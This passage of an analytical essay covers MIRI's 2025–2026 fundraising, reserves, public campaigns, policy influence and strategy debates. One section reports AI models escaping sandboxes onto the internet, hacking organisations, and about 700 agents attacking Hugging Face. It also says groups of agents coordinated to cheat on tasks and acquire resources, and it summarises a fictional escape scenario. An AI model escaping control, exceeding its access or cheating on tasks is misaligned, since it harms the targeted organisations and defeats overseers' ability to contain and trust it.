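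The complaint was not new. After missing its 2019 target, MIRI reported that several donors disliked its secrecy or felt they lacked the information to compare it with other charities. Much less of its work was secret in 2025, when the book and most of the governance work were public. Another participant in the thread argued that MIRI warranted close scrutiny because the $6 million to $10 million might otherwise go to very poor people, farmed animals or other AI safety groups, and because MIRI wanted to use the money to influence international policy.

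### Two gifts that changed the arithmetic

MIRI fell short of its target and expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. But in January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to cover the shortfall. MIRI had first put the shortfall at about $2.8 million, which probably explains the amount. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $10 million.

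The calculations in the table below use MIRI's figures. They start from the $10 million MIRI expected to hold at the end of 2025 and exclude any spending since then.

| | Reserves | Years at $8 million a year | Years at $10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fundraiser | $10.0 million | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| With donations and match | $13.4 million | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| With the anonymous gift | $16.3 million | 2.0 | 1.6 |
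| With Moskovitz's gift | $26.3 million | 3.3 | 2.6 |

MIRI wrote that it had "roughly tripled" its reserves. These figures show a 2.6-fold increase, so either it rounded up or it had ended 2025 with less than it expected. It was well past its stretch target. Under the two-year rule, $26.3 million would support about $13 million a year in spending, nearly twice the 2025 level. Money was no longer the main limit on how fast MIRI could grow, at least for the time being.

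The gifts also made MIRI dependent on very few people. Of the $16.3 million it raised between December and early 2026, Moskovitz gave 61 percent and the appeal's roughly 350 donors gave 11 percent. MIRI had noted a milder form of this problem after its 2019 fundraiser: one to four large donors, many of whom gave only once or sporadically, tended to determine how well each year went. Several hundred people were willing to fund MIRI's new strategy through the appeal, but their gifts alone would cover less than three months of its projected spending.

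MIRI's announcement gives no reason for Moskovitz's gift. A *New York Times* article, quoted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), later reported some of his views. He was one of Anthropic's first investors, and when the company went public in November 2026 his stake was expected to be worth billions of dollars. He had written on social media that Anthropic, and AI generally, was moving too fast for society to control, and he told the newspaper that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested to promote safety. Those worries are consistent with a gift to MIRI, but they are far from endorsing a halt, which would stop much of the work Anthropic's investors are funding.

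## What MIRI has done since, January to December 2026

MIRI's communications team grew from five people to 13 in the months after the appeal, according to its March newsletter (MIRI, 2026). The count apparently excludes Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI did not say whether the new members had filled the roles it had described to donors, which included testing which messages work. It wrote that they would help run "a bunch of content experiments", although its December plan was to produce less new material.

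### A news channel and other people's films

One experiment is AI StopWatch, a channel where MIRI's writers and analysts publish daily news and commentary. *Announcing* (2026), MIRI's June newsletter, argues that people who know what is going on will have better conversations about AI. StopWatch therefore covers extinction but also jobs, robots, privacy and AI-generated junk. MIRI hopes that readers who come for these other subjects will take more interest in its views on the long-term danger.

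With StopWatch, MIRI is keeping its promise to react faster to events. But a daily publication adds a lot of new material, and MIRI publishes it under its own name, though it had planned to work through people whom audiences already trust. A new channel can earn that trust, but probably not quickly. The June newsletter included no readership figures.

MIRI's support for a documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, was closer to the plan. The film follows its director, Daniel Roher, as he and his wife prepare for a baby and he tries to work out whether AI will turn out all right. MIRI's only part in making it was two staff interviews. It urged supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend, said it might help pay for anyone who wanted to book a whole cinema, and wrote a guide for filmgoers new to the subject. The film's makers told MIRI that they sold about 80,000 tickets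 in the first ten days, and that the average documentary earns less in its entire run. That is about one ticket for every 4,000 Americans, and MIRI conceded that the film had not reached a critical mass.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours made a video of the book's disaster scenario, and the YouTube channel Rational Animations made one from its chapter on why alignment is hard. By June the book was out in seven other languages.

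Soares and Bourgon made frequent public appearances. Soares spoke at a CNBC summit for chief executives and on a panel hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who ended the evening by saying he supported a treaty banning superintelligence. Bourgon appeared on Fox News. A clip from a talk Soares gave at Harvard spread widely on TikTok. MIRI mentioned a survey of the audience's views before and after that talk, the only test of persuasion in either newsletter, but gave no results.

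### From conversations to marches

MIRI now asks much more of the public than it used to. On an older page, *Take Action*, MIRI mainly asked readers to learn about the risks and start conversations about them. On its current page, it asks them to pledge to march in Washington and to tell their representatives to push for an international pause on frontier AI development.

The march will take place only if 100,000 people pledge to attend. People are often reluctant to travel to a protest that may turn out small, and a small march can make a cause look weak. The threshold addresses both problems, but it also means the march may never happen. The page sets no date for it.

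MIRI had left protests to others in 2024, but in March 2026 several of its staff planned to join a march in San Francisco, where Soares was due to speak. The organisers, Stop the AI Race, wanted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to promise to pause if every other major company did the same. MIRI advertised a second march for July. It also emailed supporters after Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. MIRI thought this was an excellent time to ask politicians to support a halt.

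### "Do not accept"

In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign called "Do not accept", made with the agency Don't Panic. The campaign has a website and a short film, with plans for cinema showings and outdoor advertising in New York. Bourgon said that AI companies are racing to build superintelligence and that "the public never agreed to the risks that come with it".

The LessWrong user rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, was glad that MIRI was paying for advertising but doubted that this film would persuade anyone new to the subject. Neither the film nor the website defines superintelligence. The film warns that superintelligence threatens everything people love and asks viewers to oppose it, but doesn't explain why it would be a threat. Viewers come away feeling that extinction is bad, which they already believed. They would have to visit the website to hear the argument, and rcc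 thought few would bother, just as people probably wouldn't look up the details if an advertisement claimed that scientists were trying to kill them.

Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know about murderous machines from *The Terminator*. He wrote that there are plenty of intellectual introductions to the subject, and that many people respond better when the emotion comes first. Seth Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none, because a cause that never advertises looks like one that few people care about. In reply, rcc agreed that emotion was a good place to start, but said that most people know AI from bad helpdesk chatbots and see no connection between those and *The Terminator*.

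Herd's point is a fair defence of advertising in general, but rcc's criticism of this film still stands. That criticism is close to the reasoning in 2024 by which MIRI decided that so large a demand needed a full explanation. MIRI could settle the matter by showing the film to people who have never heard of it and asking what they believe afterwards.

### Governance: papers and memos

In its March and June newsletters, MIRI reported no new governance staff and none of the ready-made policy packages it had promised, on chip monitoring or anything else. The Technical Governance Team did produce more research, writing six papers for a workshop on technical AI governance at one of the main AI conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul.

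MIRI also made its older work easier to read by publishing short summaries of the draft agreement, the four futures that Barnett and Scher had compared, and a report on verification. The last summary explains how inspectors could track where AI chips are, check that nobody is using them for large-scale training, and test what AI models can do. It comes closest to the promised help with chip monitoring, but a legislator would still need someone to turn it into a bill.

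MIRI's memos are better suited to a busy official. Besides the one on China, Joe Rogero wrote one explaining what an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in geometry meant for AI's abilities. In the autumn Scher wrote a position paper that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf. It begins with the observation that the policy world has learned of the extinction threat only recently. By then MIRI had spent more than two years trying to tell policymakers about it.

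### What Congress did

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, is the clearest sign of the book's influence on a politician. He held up a copy at a congressional hearing in January. In late February he announced that he was promoting a bill to correct the imbalance between the trillions of dollars going into stronger AI and the tiny sums spent on keeping it under control, and his announcement refers to the book. This is better evidence than MIRI had offered in December, when it named no members of Congress. But Sherman wants to make AI controllable, while MIRI wants companies to stop building it. MIRI called the bill a positive sign and repeated that international coordination is necessary.

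Yudkowsky and Soares also joined other researchers to brief Senator Bernie Sanders. He released a video of the meeting, and a two-minute extract went viral. On 30 April Sanders hosted an online forum on the "existential threat" of AI and called for countries to work together as they had on nuclear weapons. He also said that in the Senate "there has been no serious discussion about this existential threat". This account of the Senate, seven months after the book came out, deserves weight because Sanders had every reason to present the cause as gaining ground.

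Both men are on the left of American politics. MIRI warned on its older action page that a partisan fight over AI risk would probably be very bad and that strong measures would need support from both parties.

### Who brought the subject back?

The book alone did not keep extinction in the news. A 2026 podcast episode with Soares was titled *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, and its introduction described a public that had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

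According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, OpenAI's models then escaped onto the internet for several days before the company realised, and they broke into other companies. Anthropic checked its own records afterwards and found that several Claude models had hacked three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments, starting as early as April. In the best-known incident, in July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

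These events take up much of the review of the year in Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, which they posted on 16 September, the book's first anniversary. They wrote that groups of agents had coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access, and that OpenAI's first account had made the affair sound much less serious than it was. That day they also gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

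In the book's fictional scenario, an AI escapes its lab, runs copies of itself on unmonitored machines and eventually releases a virus. Soares now thinks a real escape would probably go faster, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), published in *Fortune*. He also drew some hope from the Hugging Face attack, which showed the public part of what he had been warning about and apparently did no permanent damage.

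That hope is in some tension with the book's argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares had doubted that humanity responds well to shocks. Kraus had argued that smaller disasters could alarm people in time, and so far the incidents support that view on public alarm. They also show that people can survive the escape of a weak system and learn from it, as one would expect if there is no sharp break between safe and deadly AI, but they cannot establish that the same will be true of a much stronger system.

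Public attention rose again in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Coxon had contacted Soares, MIRI's president, a day or two earlier. Soares advised him to consider organising his colleagues instead of quitting, but later said he was "super glad that he ignored my advice".

In its newsletter that autumn, MIRI said that the global conversation on AI had begun, but didn't claim credit for it. The newsletter listed Coxon's resignation, the rogue AI incidents, and calls by AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. Soares wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), an essay for the news site Zeteo, that a weaker form of his view had become mainstream among AI researchers. The weaker view is that a rush to superintelligence carries at least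 a 10 percent chance of human extinction.

Other campaigners had more direct political power. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI regulation, had started with more than $100 million. In October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the committee had received no new donations in the latest quarter, while committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. MIRI could not have done this work itself, because American charities may not support candidates.

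The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI by late September, and that six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House by mid-October. Neither halts AI development, and MIRI's influence on either is unknown. MIRI may have prepared some people to take the incidents seriously, but nobody has measured how many.

### Does MIRI need a fallback?

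As more people came to share MIRI's fears, they disagreed more about what to ask for. In October the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his name for the view that companies and countries worried about alignment must stop regardless of what their rivals do, and that worried employees must quit. He complained that this view includes no plan for what happens if the race continues.

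Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. He calls everything else Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, one of MIRI's large donors in 2021, describes how Plan C would work in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Companies that take alignment seriously build as large a lead as they can, pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, and use the lead to make one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. Careful companies and employees cannot do any of this if they drop out now.

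MIRI mainly asks for Plan A, an international pause. Protesters who marched in March asked each company to promise to stop if the others did too. The complaint about a missing fallback applies to MIRI to some extent. The off-switch it has proposed since 2024 works only if governments decide to use it. MIRI still does a little alignment research, such as Max Harms's work on making AI systems accept correction, but it has largely left that field to others.

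Readers convinced by the book will answer that Plan C is nearly hopeless anyway, so damaging it would lose little. Alexander anticipated this answer. According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only under some combination of assumptions, such as that alignment is close to impossible during a race.

Mowshowitz agrees that Alexander's strongest point is that Plan A will probably fail. But he argues that the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, which doesn't mean that every group should. He also expects that moderate calls for a stop will help both plans on balance, though he admits that the effect on Plan C is unclear. His answer is the better one for MIRI, because an organisation with a small staff can reasonably work on a pause while others work on alignment, provided that its campaigning doesn't make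 their work harder.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. A company could stop its work on more capable AI, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody followed. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is far easier than negotiating a definition with its rivals. Irving also denies that conditional promises are simply easier to obtain than pauses. A company that made such a promise, as the San Francisco marchers wanted, would later have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, which companies seldom do.

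Buterin objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test because every company can tell itself that it is the responsible one and must therefore win.

Grace (2026) defends appeals to the public in *Live disagreements with people around me*. Some people around her see public opinion as a wild force that would be dangerous to wake, and worry about overregulating AI. She thinks the harm from too much regulation is minuscule compared with the harm from too little. She compares those who fear a permanent stop to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

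People who reject MIRI's premise see its proposed remedy as the danger. In *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) attacked what she called "the authoritarian politics of AI Doomerism", including proposals for mass surveillance of researchers. MIRI's draft agreement does provide for tracking where some researchers work. That autumn, Soares said he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if they had a real chance of producing a superintelligence, which gave these critics more to object to. His statement was consistent with the draft agreement, but it came less than a year after Bourgon had testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee.

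### Too slow for the time left?

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, published in November, Jurkovic (2026) shares MIRI's fears but thinks most non-technical AI safety work will produce results too late. Without a slowdown, he expects superintelligence perhaps by early 2028. He relies heavily on a METR report about how much AI has sped up research inside Anthropic. If he is right, there is a substantial chance that avoiding catastrophe will require a pause or sharp slowdown within six to twelve months.

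Jurkovic recommends three kinds of work for people without technical skills: pressing AI companies to pause without waiting for governments, pressing California to pass a law or issue an order, and lobbying Congress or the Trump administration for a pause, but only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack. His criticism is general, but it applies to much of MIRI's programme. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would be hard to complete in a year, and so would a march that must first attract 100,000 pledges.

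Scher and colleagues expected a Chinese company to catch up within months if only American companies paused. Jurkovic's plan might therefore buy time for an international agreement but could not replace one. If a much worse incident does come, politicians who already understand the danger will act faster, and MIRI's publicity is meant to give them that understanding. They would also need bills ready to pass, but MIRI has the least to show for that part of the December plan.

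Jurkovic's dates also weaken the case for saving money, because a charity that expects the next year to be decisive has little reason to keep two years of spending in reserve. As of early November 2026, none of MIRI's six most recent posts announced a new fundraiser, though MIRI had announced its 2025 fundraiser in a newsletter dated 2 December (MIRI, 2025).
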